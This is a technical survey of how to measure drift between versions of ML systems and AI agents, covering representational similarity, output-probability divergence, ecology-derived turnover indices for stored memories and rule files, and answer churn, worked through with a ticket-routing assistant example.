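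More recent work hasn't removed these doubts. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares CKA with stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and tests how well the combination works. It finds that CKA values are hard to interpret and that an adjusted version of CKA can differ considerably from the stitching results. Researchers still use CKA, but more carefully. *No Free Efficiency* (2026), for example, treats a high CKA as evidence that two layers have similar geometry, not that they are identical.

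The size of the probe set also matters. In a comparison of image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most variants of CKA stabilized at about 10,000 images, while one needed 30,000. A fixed set of 500 tickets still gives a repeatable result for the same two versions, but a different set of 500 might give another result.

### Shesha and The Geometric Canary

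In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) proposes a measure called Shesha for monitoring language models. Its basic form is computed from a single model. It splits a layer's units at random into two halves, uses each half to compute the distance between every pair of inputs, and takes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The score is the average over 30 splits. A high score means that both halves arrange the inputs in similar ways.

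For drift, Raju uses a different formula, which compares two versions:

drift = 1 − ρ(D_old, D_new)

D is the list of distances between all pairs of inputs, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. Suppose three tickets have pairwise distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 before an update and 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 after it. The ranks change from 1, 2, 3 to 1, 3, 2, so ρ is 0.5 and the drift is 50%. If every distance had doubled, the drift would be zero.

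Raju compared 23 pairs of models from 11 families, ranging from 0.14 billion to 7 billion weights. Nearly every pair was a base model and the version its developer trained to follow instructions. Each model processed four sets of 50 prompts: facts, descriptions, instructions and conversation. Average drift was 25.1% by Shesha and 12.9% by CKA. The gap was widest for the Llama models, at 34.0% by Shesha and 6.5% by CKA.

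Raju gives two explanations for the gap. The more convincing one is that CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the activations vary most. The other is that CKA ignores rotations of the activations and Shesha doesn't. That is true of the single-model form, but rotation doesn't change the distances in the drift formula, so it can't explain these results.

A metric with higher readings isn't necessarily more sensitive. PSI was eight times JS for the same ticket mix because the two use different scales. One of the 23 pairs helps interpret Shesha readings because neither model had instruction training. It compares Pythia-1B with a version trained on the same data with duplicates removed. Their drift was 10.6%, slightly more than the 10.3% between BLOOM-1.1B and its instruction-trained version.

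The Procrustes readings are below the CKA readings in all 11 pairs with up to 1.1 billion weights and above them in all 12 larger pairs. A switch this sharp may come from the calculation rather than from the models.

Raju then tested whether drift goes with worse performance. In one test, he added increasing amounts of random noise to the activations of 26 models that turn sentences into lists of numbers, and measured how well a classifier could still identify sentiment. Another used language models with small artificial LoRA updates. (LoRA adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights alone.)

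| Result | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drift over the 23 pairs | 25.1% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Rank correlation between drift and accuracy loss, noise test | 0.927 | 0.937 | 0.935 |
| Average noise level at first detection | 0.123 | 0.136 | 0.040 |
| Alarms when accuracy fell by less than 1% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 44% |
| Area under the curve (AUC), LoRA test | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.988 |

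In the noise test, Shesha crossed a 5% drift threshold at a lower noise level than CKA in 19 of the 26 models and at the same level in the other seven. Raju presents this as earlier warning, but the result depends on using the same threshold for both metrics. At a noise level of 0.10, average drift was 5.4% by Shesha and 3.9% by CKA, so CKA would have crossed a threshold just below 4% at about the same noise level as Shesha crossed 5%.

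The false-alarm figures have the same problem, because Procrustes gives higher readings for very small changes. In one LoRA test that barely affected accuracy, it gave 1.50% and Shesha 0.04%. The paper also reports the false-alarm rates inconsistently, as 44% and 7.3% in the text but 38.7% and 6.5% in a figure caption. AUC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a metric gives a higher reading to a randomly chosen damaged model than to a randomly chosen sound one, and the three metrics have almost equal AUCs. When Raju set the thresholds so that each metric gave false alarms 5% of the time, Shesha still detected more of the damaged models than Procrustes (90.2% against 85.4%), but its advantage was much smaller than the gap between 7.3% and 44% suggests.

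The study offers limited evidence about live monitoring. Raju recommends Shesha as the main metric for systems in production, but the experiments compare finished models or models he deliberately damaged. None follows a deployed system through a series of real updates, so they don't measure how many days detection takes or how many false alarms occur per month. Turning a base model into an assistant is also a much larger change than a week of fine-tuning on corrected tickets. Raju lists online monitoring with adaptive thresholds as future work.

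### Divergence of output probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and engineers can compare these probabilities between versions. For an input x, let p₀(y | x) be the base model's probability for token y and pₜ(y | x) the current model's. The KL divergence to the base model is

KL(pₜ, p₀) = Σ pₜ(y | x) · ln(pₜ(y | x) / p₀(y | x))

averaged over all inputs in the probe set. Churn registers only changed answers, whereas KL can detect a shift before the answer changes. If the assistant's probability of granting a refund rises from 60% to 80%, its most likely decision is the same, but KL is 0.09.

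In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) used this metric on three models small enough to run on a laptop: Gemma 3 1B, Qwen 3.5 0.8B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained each model on three tasks in turn, with 500 examples per task: classifying central-bank statements by their attitude to interest rates (FOMC), answering school science questions (ScienceQA) and solving arithmetic problems (NumGLUE). After each stage, they tested the model on all three tasks and on a fixed reference set never used for training. Because they trained with LoRA, they could recover the base model's probabilities by switching off the added matrices.

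They also measured entropy and margin:

entropy = −Σ p(y | x) · ln p(y | x)

margin = ln p(most likely token) − ln p(second most likely token)

Entropy rises when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. The margin falls when the probabilities of the two most likely tokens move closer together. The table gives both as changes from the base model, along with average accuracy over the three tasks.

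| Model and latest task | KL to base | Entropy | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, FOMC | 3.019 | +0.565 | −6.483 | 52.2% |
| Gemma, ScienceQA | 3.683 | +0.838 | −7.672 | 43.8% |
| Gemma, NumGLUE | 8.022 | +1.541 | −7.795 | 32.0% |
| Qwen, FOMC | 0.469 | −0.304 | −0.168 | 52.4% |
| Qwen, ScienceQA | 0.371 | −0.414 | −0.061 | 61.0% |
| Qwen, NumGLUE | 3.269 | −0.158 | −0.538 | 59.1% |
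| Llama, FOMC | 0.489 | −0.696 | −0.411 | 53.7% |
| Llama, ScienceQA | 0.663 | −0.909 | +0.257 | 57.8% |
| Llama, NumGLUE | 3.801 | −0.433 | +0.142 | 48.5% |

A KL of 8 is very large. For example, the KL is 8 when a model assigns a probability of 1 to a token that had a probability of about 1 in 3,000 under the base model. Gemma ended with both the highest KL and the lowest accuracy, so KL initially appears to be a good guide to performance.

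The individual stages fit the pattern less well. The results for each task imply that Gemma's average accuracy was about 40% before any training. The first stage raised it to 52%, even though KL had already reached 3.019 and most of the fall in margin had happened. During the second stage, KL rose by only 0.66, but Gemma's accuracy on the central-bank task fell by about 24 percentage points. Qwen's KL rose almost ninefold in the last stage, but its accuracy dropped by only two points.

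Entropy and margin did not track accuracy any better. Llama lost nine points of accuracy in the last stage, but its predictions remained confident, with the margin barely changing and entropy staying below the base level.

Paula and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tasks in reverse order. The correlation between KL and average accuracy was −0.847 in the original order but only −0.286 in reverse, and −0.683 over all 18 stages. The 18 stages are limited evidence because they come from only three models and each stage builds on the one before. Paula and colleagues conclude that KL is useful for describing drift, but they don't consider it ready for setting intervention thresholds.

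Training on arithmetic raised KL the most for every model, regardless of task order. The answer format may partly explain this. The researchers measured probabilities only for the first token after each prompt, and they trained the models to answer arithmetic problems with a bare number. A model that learns to start with a digit instead of a sentence can have a high KL without losing any knowledge. Engineers could check for this by also measuring KL on later tokens in the answer.

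### From weight drift to policy drift

Under some conditions, a limit on weight drift also limits drift in behaviour. *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (Bychkov, 2026) derives such a limit for drones that keep learning in flight. Each drone adjusts its weights w every 20 milliseconds. A function φ turns the weights into an embedding, a short list of numbers that describes the drone. A coordinating policy π uses the embeddings to choose actions and updates every two seconds.

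Bychkov defines weight drift D_w as the largest distance that any drone's weights move between two times, and embedding drift D_φ in the same way. Policy drift D_π is the largest total variation between the old and new action probabilities in any situation. Two assumptions connect them:

‖φ(w) − φ(w′)‖ ≤ L_φ · ‖w − w′‖

TV(π given φ, π given φ′) ≤ L_π · ‖φ − φ′‖

These are Lipschitz conditions. They mean that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Together they give

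D_π ≤ L_π · D_φ ≤ L_π · L_φ · D_w

This covers only the policy changes that come through the embeddings. The policy's own updates add to them.

In Bychkov's example, L_φ is 5, L_π is 3, and the software caps each weight update at 0.0001. A drone makes 100 updates in two seconds, so its weights move by at most 0.01, its embedding by at most 0.05, and its policy by at most 0.15 in total variation. Without the cap, the limit on a single update is about 0.0021. Over 100 updates, the embedding limit rises to 1.05 and the policy limit to more than 3. That policy limit is useless because total variation cannot exceed 1.

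The limit is cautious because, like path length, it adds up the size of every update, even when updates cancel out. By the same reasoning, applied to rewards, a swarm of ten drones could lose up to 47% of the best achievable reward. Bychkov's results come from theory and arithmetic with typical values, and have not been tested on drones or in simulation.

This result depends on the Lipschitz conditions, which a hard decision threshold violates. In the refund example above, a weight change of 0.002 switched the decision completely, a total variation of 1. L would have to be at least 500 for that ticket, and because other tickets can lie arbitrarily close to the threshold, no finite L is enough. A system that randomizes its decisions, with probabilities that change smoothly with the score, can satisfy the condition.

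Engineers can enforce a cap on weight updates directly, but they have to prove or estimate L, the largest possible ratio of output change to weight change. The largest ratio measured across many pairs of versions on a probe set is only a lower bound on L, because an input outside the set may be more sensitive.

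## Measuring turnover in memories, rules and other stored items

Some of a system's state consists of separate items, such as the ticket assistant's past cases, the documents in a search index, a coding agent's written rules or the input features a model has selected. The rows of a recommender system's embedding table are also separate items, each holding learned numbers for a product or advertisement. Engineers can compare two versions of a set of items by counting those added and removed. The formulas come from ecology, where researchers developed them to compare the species found at a site in different years.

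### Items gained and lost

Suppose 200 of the assistant's 1,000 cases leave in a week and 200 new ones arrive. Let a be the number of items present at both times, b the number lost and c the number gained, so a is 800 and b and c are both 200. A common formula, which Buckley, Day and colleagues (2021) describe in *Measuring change in biological communities*, divides gains plus losses by the sum of the two inventories:

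turnover = (b + c) / (2a + b + c) = 400 / 2,000 = 0.20

This is also known as the Sørensen dissimilarity. The Jaccard dissimilarity divides by the number of distinct items seen at either time:

turnover = (b + c) / (a + b + c) = 400 / 1,200 = 0.33

Both formulas run from 0 to 1 and always rank changes in the same order. But the same change can set off an alarm at 0.25 under one formula and not the other, so a team has to state which it uses. The Sørensen version is easier to interpret for a memory of constant size, because it equals the share of items replaced.

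The ecology package codyn uses the Jaccard version. Hallett, Jones and colleagues, in *CODYN*, define the denominator as the "total species observed in both timepoints". For the assistant, that could mean the 800 shared cases, the 1,200 distinct cases or the 2,000 obtained by adding the sizes of the two inventories, giving a turnover of 0.50, 0.33 or 0.20. The package's code, *Species Turnover*, adds up the shared, gained and lost items, so the denominator is 1,200 and turnover is 0.33.

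Inventories can overlap partly by chance. If a model selects 20 features out of 25 at each retraining, two random selections share 16 on average, which gives a Sørensen turnover of 0.20. With 1,000 features to choose from, two random selections would share fewer than one on average, so a turnover of 0.20 would mean the selection was very stable.

### Replacement, growth and shrinkage

A memory that replaces 200 of its 1,000 cases has the same turnover as one that adds 500 and loses none, or one that loses 333 and adds none. codyn distinguishes these changes by also reporting gains and losses separately, each as a share of all distinct items.

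| Change to a memory of 1,000 cases | Sørensen | Jaccard | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 leave, 200 arrive | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 500 arrive | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 333 leave | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

When a memory both grows and replaces items, engineers can split the Sørensen figure into two parts. Suppose the assistant loses 100 cases and gains 400. Its turnover is 500/2,300, or 0.217. The replacement part is

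min(b, c) / (a + min(b, c)) = 100 / 1,000 = 0.10

and the remaining 0.117 comes from the change in size. Ecologists call this remainder nestedness, because it reflects how far the smaller inventory is contained in the larger one. Buckley and colleagues write the replacement formula with b alone and don't mention that it has to be the smaller of the two counts. With the larger count, the replacement part would be 0.31, which is more than the total.

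Counting additions separately from losses is useful for rule files, which seem to change mainly by growing. *Agent READMEs* (2025) tracked the instruction files that developers write for coding agents and found that they evolve like configuration files. According to *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), research on 2,303 such files found that they change through frequent small additions. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) describes a survey in which developers said they changed rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, usually by adding prohibitions. A monitor that counted only lost rules would miss most of this change.

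### How long items last

Weekly turnover doesn't show whether the same few items keep changing or the whole inventory is gradually being replaced. If a share r of the items leaves at random each week, the share of the original items remaining after t weeks is

(1 − r)ᵗ

and the half-life, the time until half of them have gone, is

ln(0.5) / ln(1 − r)

If r, the share of existing items lost per week, is 20%, the half-life is about 3.1 weeks, and 33% of the original cases remain after five weeks. An engineer who mistakenly used the Jaccard figure of 0.33 in place of r would get a half-life of only 1.7 weeks.

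If the oldest cases always leave first, none of the original ones remain after five weeks. If the newest leave first, 800 of the original cases stay permanently, and the same 200 places are refilled every week. Weekly turnover is 0.20 in all three situations.

| Which cases leave | Originals left after 1 week | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
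| Oldest first | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Newest first | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Average length of stay doesn't fully separate these patterns either, because a new case stays for five weeks on average under both random and oldest-first removal. Keeping a list of the original items and plotting the share still present each week works better.

The interval between snapshots also affects the count. Under newest-first removal, 1,000 new cases arrive over five weeks, but comparing the first and last snapshots shows only 200 gains because the other 800 were added and removed in between. Buckley and colleagues point out that a community of bacteria can turn over completely in days, while some plant communities show no turnover for decades. Turnover figures for two systems are comparable only if their items have similar lifespans.

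Nakadai (2021), in *Individual-based multiple-unit dissimilarity*, proposes an index that uses all the snapshots together. Take two tiny memories over four weeks. In memory X, one case is present throughout and another appears only in week 2. In memory Y, one case is present in weeks 1 and 2, and another in weeks 2, 3 and 4. Both memories gain one case after the first week and lose one after the second, so their week-to-week turnover is identical. But X still has its original case at the end, and Y doesn't. The index can be written as

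d = U / (2P + U)

where U is the number of unshared items, added up over every pair of snapshots, and P is the total size of the snapshots minus the number of distinct items. X scores 3/9, or 0.33, and Y scores 7/13, or 0.54. (Nakadai attributes the difference to P, but P is 3 for both memories. The difference comes from U.)

The paper also compares the share of items that remain with the share that would remain if items were replaced at random. For the assistant, random replacement would leave 33% of the original cases after five weeks. If 60% remain, the removal procedure is probably removing older cases less often than newer ones.

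Few systems remove items at random. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a relevance score that decays with the time Δτ since the agent last retrieved a memory. The score follows a Weibull curve, whose standard form is

w = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

where η sets how fast the score falls and κ sets the shape of the curve. The system deletes or archives a memory once w drops below a threshold. This amounts to a limit on idle time. With η at four weeks, κ at 1 and a threshold of 0.3, a memory goes after about 4.8 weeks without use, but one that the agent retrieves every week can stay indefinitely. The share of original items then levels off instead of falling to zero, and a half-life calculated from the first few weeks would be wrong.

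Recommender systems have similar rules for removing items. *Multi-Probe Zero Collision Hash (MPZCH)* (2026) describes an embedding table that can remove items after a time limit or remove the least recently used ones. With the time limit, an expired item stays in the table until a new one needs its space, so turnover depends on both the limit and how many new items arrive.

### Weighting items by use

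Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 retrievals from its memory each week. In one week, 200 cases leave and 200 arrive, but the assistant never retrieves any of them. Turnover is 0.20, although the assistant consults the same cases as before. In another week, one unused case leaves and one new case arrives, which accounts for 3,000 of the 10,000 retrievals. Turnover is only 0.001, although the new case now influences a large share of the assistant's decisions.

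The Bray–Curtis dissimilarity takes account of use. With xᵢ for the number of times the assistant retrieved item i in the old period and yᵢ for the number in the new one,

BC = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ| / Σ (xᵢ + yᵢ)

BC is zero when the 200 unused cases are swapped for other unused ones and the remaining retrieval counts stay the same. For the single influential case, the new item gains 3,000 retrievals and the others lose 3,000 in total, so BC is 6,000/20,000, or 0.30.

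Raw counts also depend on the volume of work. If ticket numbers double and the assistant retrieves every case twice as often, BC is 0.33 even though the pattern of use is the same. Engineers can avoid this by using each item's share of retrievals instead, which makes BC equal to the total variation distance.

Mean rank shift measures whether the most-used items have changed places. With Rᵢ for the rank of item i and N for the number of items present at both times, Hallett and colleagues' formula is

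MRS = Σ |Rᵢ,new − Rᵢ,old| / N

If four cases ranked A, B, C, D by use become D, A, B, C, case D moves three places and the others move one each, so the mean rank shift (MRS) is 6/4, or 1.5. Turnover is zero because all four cases remain. MRS has a serious gap for monitoring because it leaves out new items, which have no earlier rank, even if they enter at the top.

How often an item is retrieved doesn't always reflect its influence. A rule about suspected fraud might apply to only one ticket a month but determine a very large refund. New items have no retrieval history, so a monitor that weights by use can't measure their importance when they arrive. That delay can be harmful because an agent's stored memories shape its later decisions, which determine what it stores next. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that one bad entry can contaminate the store for many steps. Engineers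 can test a suspicious new memory directly by running the probe set with and without it.

A system can also change which memories it uses while its inventory stays the same. Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, built an agent that keeps every observation but excludes outdated facts from its answers. When they switched off this selective forgetting, accuracy fell by 23 to 33 percentage points across three sets of questions. The stored archive was the same, so its turnover would be zero. To detect such a change, engineers can calculate turnover among the items the agent retrieves for the probe set.

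### Turnover with a stable mix

High turnover can leave the make-up of an inventory unchanged if equivalent items replace those lost. A forest can lose a fifth of its trees and keep the same mix of species if young trees of each species replace the dead ones.

Nakadai (2020), in *Degrees of compositional shift in tree communities vary along a gradient*, measures how much of the turnover changes the mix. The method calculates turnover among individuals, d_MR, and the Bray–Curtis dissimilarity between the numbers in each species, d_BC. Their ratio is

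v = d_BC / d_MR

A value of 0 means the gains and losses cancel out within every species, and a value of 1 means none of them do. For the ticket assistant, individual cases correspond to trees and ticket categories to species. Suppose it has 1,000 cases, of which 500 are about deliveries, 300 about billing and 200 about returns, and that 100, 60 and 40 of these leave, respectively.

| Arrivals (deliveries, billing, returns) | New mix | d_MR | d_BC | v |
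|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 60, 40 | 500, 300, 200 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 60, 60, 80 | 460, 300, 240 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

In the second row, 40 of the 200 losses and 40 of the 200 gains alter the mix, and the rest cancel out.

The choice of categories affects which changes are detected. If cases are classified only by topic, replacing a late-parcel case that ended in a refund with one that ended in a refusal does not change the category, though it can change the assistant's decisions. Classifying cases by both topic and decision would catch this. Conversely, a model that replaces a ticket's length in words with its length in characters has changed a feature but kept almost the same information.

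Nakadai applied the ratio to 18,749 trees in 16 forest plots in Japan, each surveyed twice about ten years apart. Neither d_MR nor d_BC showed a trend with the rate of warming. The ratio v rose with warming in the nine deciduous plots (p = .085) and fell in the seven evergreen plots (p = .056), but the evidence is weak. The paper's formulas are more useful to engineers than its findings about climate.

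Turnover can also occur without a change in outside conditions. *Intrinsic ecological dynamics drive biodiversity turnover in model metacommunities* (O'Sullivan, Terry and Rossberg, 2021) simulated species competing in networks of linked habitat patches. The environment was held fixed, and no new species were introduced once each network was full. In networks of eight patches, populations stabilized. With 16 to 32 patches, local communities often moved back and forth between a few combinations of species. With 128 or more, they changed continuously and rarely, if ever, returned to an earlier combination, while the number of species in each patch stayed fairly steady.

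In the large networks, no local combination of species was stable, because some species from a neighbouring patch could always invade. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that turnover alone doesn't demonstrate outside pressure, and they call for a baseline of natural turnover. Their evidence comes from simulations whose results resemble patterns in real ecosystems, but they claim only that internal dynamics can't be ruled out as an important cause of those patterns.

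The ticket assistant's stored cases turn over even when customers, company policy and the correct decisions all stay the same. Each new case replaces an old one, so 200 new cases a week produce a turnover of 0.20. Engineers need to know this normal level before they can tell whether a reading is unusual.

High turnover also doesn't imply movement in a particular direction. *Temporal Diversity Indices* (Hallett, Flynn and Jones, 2020) uses 18 years of plant records from two locations on the Konza Prairie in Kansas, one burned every year and the other unburned. The unburned location generally had more turnover. But a line fitted to the distance between years' species compositions against the time separating them had a slope of only 0.147 there, compared with 2.810 at the burned location, where a dominant grass declined substantially. The two measures can give different results partly because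 turnover counts every species equally, while the distance gives most weight to abundant ones.

### When two items count as the same

To count gains and losses, engineers need a rule for matching old items with new ones. Matching is difficult for agent memories because language models often rewrite, merge and summarize them.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) matches instruction files by their exact text, so any edit creates a new version. Under that rule, correcting a spelling mistake in a memory counts as one loss and one gain. Matching by identifier instead misses changes in content. In *Memory-R2* (2026), the agent is instructed to update the existing entry when a story moves on, for example when someone who was exploring a job accepts it. The entry keeps its identifier, so the count shows no turnover. *Reglos* (2026) never rewrites a stored fact. When a user changes their mind, it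 marks the old fact as no longer valid and keeps it in the record.

Suppose an assistant's memory includes a 30-day limit for refund requests, and the company changes the limit to 14 days. The turnover count depends on how the system stores the change and what engineers choose to count.

| Storage method and counting rule | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the entry; count identifiers | 0 | 0 |
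| Rewrites the entry; count exact texts | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps the old fact and adds the new one; count everything stored | 0 | 1 |
| Keeps the old fact and adds the new one; count only valid facts | 1 | 1 |

Merging distorts the count further. The memory-update instructions in *DyadMem* (2026) tell the model to delete every memory it merges and add one combined entry. If the assistant merged 200 cases into 40 summaries, the count would show 200 losses and 40 gains, a Sørensen turnover of 0.13, even if the summaries kept everything important. DyadMem also has the model list which old memories each new one replaces, so engineers can report merged items separately from those deleted outright.

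Deleting an item may not remove its content. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) points out that an agent may have copied a detail into a paraphrase or summary that remains after the original message is deleted. In that case, the turnover metric records a loss even though the agent can still retrieve the information.

One remedy is to match items by meaning. If 150 of the assistant's 200 new cases are paraphrases of removed cases, turnover falls from 0.20 to 0.05. But a matching rule that tolerates small differences in wording can miss important ones, such as the difference between "refunds within 30 days" and "refunds within 14 days". Small weekly rewrites can also add up unnoticed, as slow drift does under a rolling reference, so engineers should also compare each item with its original version.

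Measuring turnover in rule files also requires choosing a unit. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) divides the number of lines changed by the number of lines before the edit. This ratio can exceed 1, unlike the shares used for turnover. For example, a ten-line file that gains 30 lines scores 3.

The rows of an embedding table can stay in place while the items they represent change. *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID* (2025) describes this in an advertising system that assigns ads to rows by random hashing, which can put unrelated ads in the same row. As old ads retire and new ones enter, a row comes to represent different ads, but a count of rows would show no turnover. The paper's solution is to assign rows by content, so that a new ad shares learned numbers with similar older ones. *MPZCH* instead resets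 a row's numbers when a new item takes it over, so the new item doesn't inherit what was learned for the old one.

### Measurements from deployed systems

Published measurements of turnover in deployed agents and recommenders appear scarce. The advertising study reports that large numbers of ads retire and an equal number enter, so the pool stays the same size while its contents are continually replaced, as described above. The available figures for agents mostly cover additions.

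*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved about real users. A keyword search found an explicit request to save or change a memory in only 4% of cases, and the paper concludes that ChatGPT initiated the other 96%. The search may have missed requests worded differently, but the result suggests that a memory can grow substantially without instructions from its user. The result doesn't show how quickly entries disappear.

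*Forget the Lineage* reports that a memory system wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversational turns, about one for every three turns. The conversations came from a benchmark, so the rate may differ in ordinary use. For coding agents, *Do They Do as They Are Told?* reports 676 distinct versions of instruction files across 307 software projects, an average of 2.2 per project. This figure counts whole files, so a new version might differ from the previous one by a single word or by every rule.

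Engineers can calculate turnover in their own system if they record each time it adds, retrieves or removes an item, and which older items each new one replaces.

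## Measuring change in outputs between versions

A change in weights or stored cases matters to customers only if it changes the system's answers. Churn is the share of probe-set answers that differ between two versions. For the ticket assistant, answers differed on 30 of 500 tickets, a churn of 6%.

This figure mixes improvements with harm. To separate them, staff work out the correct answer for each of the 30 tickets. A repaired error is a ticket that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right. A new error, or negative flip, is the reverse. On the remaining tickets one wrong answer replaces another, as when a billing complaint that used to go to deliveries now goes to returns. With R, N and W for these three shares of the probe set,

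churn = R + N + W

change in accuracy = R − N

Suppose the 30 tickets contain 17 repaired errors, 10 new errors and 3 swaps of one wrong answer for another. Accuracy has risen by seven tickets in 500, or 1.4 percentage points. Staff can skip the other 470 tickets, because on each of those both versions are right or both are wrong. Reporting only the accuracy would leave out the ten tickets that the assistant used to handle correctly.

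### Equal accuracy, different answers

Two versions can each route 90% of tickets correctly and still disagree on anywhere from 0 to 20% of them. Each misroutes 50 of the 500 tickets, and churn depends on how much the two sets of 50 overlap.

| Tickets that both versions misroute | Repaired errors | New errors | Wrong to wrong | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, to the same wrong departments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
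| 50, to different wrong departments | 0 | 0 | 50 | 10% |
| 5, to the same wrong departments | 45 | 45 | 0 | 18% |
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 | 20% |

If the two versions made their errors independently, they would have about five errors in common, as in the third row. Accuracy can therefore stay constant while many outputs change.

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn between any two models can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Churn also can't be smaller than the difference in their accuracy. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a model with 90% accuracy and a successor with 91%, which can disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of cases.

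According to the 2021 paper, the definition of churn comes from 2016 work by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues. Later research paid more attention to new errors. In *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) warn that an update can raise average accuracy and still cause errors on cases the old version got right, which erodes users' trust. They combine the predictions of the old and new versions, and report fewer new errors than with earlier methods. They use "predictive churn" to mean only the new errors, so anyone comparing published churn figures has to check the definition.

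### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, measured churn in language models under the name "mismatch". They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, and counted only differences in the final answer, not in the wording. One task had 500 questions about how many "happy numbers" lie in a given range. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.)

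| Model | Accuracy in March | Accuracy in June | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.6% | 35.2% | 67.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.6% | 48.2% | 77.2% |

The two formulas above bound the share of questions whose answers went from right to wrong. That share was between 51% and 58% for GPT-4. It was between 8% and 30% for GPT-3.5, even though GPT-3.5 improved by 17.6 points.

Another test in the study became far better known. In the first version of the paper, the researchers asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. It reported a further test on 500 composite numbers (products of smaller whole numbers), in which the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version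 almost always answered "composite". According to the article, GPT-4 had never really checked for factors, so the drop reflected a change in its default guess rather than a lost ability.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers. Over all 1,000 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version, which called about 99% of the numbers composite. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must also have got about 70% of the composites right, which doesn't fit a model that almost always guesses "prime". The choice of composites probably explains the difference. The critics left out every number with a factor below 30, whereas more than half of the composites in Chen and colleagues' range are even and therefore easy to recognize.

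The revised test shows a decline, though mostly on easy numbers and with one prompt. The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. The critics distinguish what a model can do from what it does in response to a given prompt, and the study measured the second. A change in either can harm users, since software built around the old behaviour may stop working.

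The original prime test also shows that a one-sided probe set can mislead. If every ticket in the assistant's probe set warranted a refund, a version that always gave refunds would score 100%.

### Systems that answer differently on each run

Churn is harder to interpret when a system can answer the same question differently on each run. Language models choose each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If zᵢ is the model's score for token i, then at temperature T

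P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

As T approaches zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score, but its answers can still vary because the scores fluctuate. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) attributes this fluctuation to batching, in which other requests processed at the same time slightly affect the calculation, and to differences in the hardware that successive requests may go to.

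Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured how much answers to the same prompt vary in two small models, gpt-4o-mini on OpenAI's servers and llama3.1-8b on a local machine. She sent each prompt 20 or 30 times and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. She also measured word overlap, the share of the distinct words in two answers that appear in both.

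| Model and temperature | Distinct answers per run, same prompt | Word overlap, same prompt | Distinct answers per run, reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 0 | 0.240 | 0.893 | 0.572 |
| llama3.1-8b, 0 | 0.093 | 0.966 | 0.274 |
| gpt-4o-mini, 0.7 | 0.987 | 0.518 | 1.000 |
| llama3.1-8b, 0.7 | 0.987 | 0.471 | 1.000 |

The ratio of distinct answers to runs doesn't measure how often the answer differs, so the first figure doesn't support Nicholson's reading that gpt-4o-mini gives a different answer about a quarter of the time. Seven distinct answers in 30 runs give a ratio of 0.23, however often each answer appears. If one answer appears 24 times and the other six once each, two randomly chosen runs disagree 37% of the time. If all seven are about equally common, two runs disagree 89% of the time. The ratio also can't reach zero, because even 30 identical answers count as one distinct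 answer.

The measurements show that a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical output. However, they count a harmless paraphrase as a different answer, so they are weak evidence of how often a decision would change. They date from May and June 2025, and larger or newer models may behave differently.

For a system like this, engineers first estimate how often one version disagrees with itself and then compare versions. Let p(y) be the old version's probability of giving answer y to a probe, and q(y) the new version's. The chances that two runs disagree are

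- two runs of the old version: 1 − Σ p(y)²
- two runs of the new version: 1 − Σ q(y)²
- one run of each: 1 − Σ p(y) · q(y)

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves the disagreement due to the update:

excess churn = ½ Σ (p(y) − q(y))²

This is half the squared MMD for a kernel that is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise.

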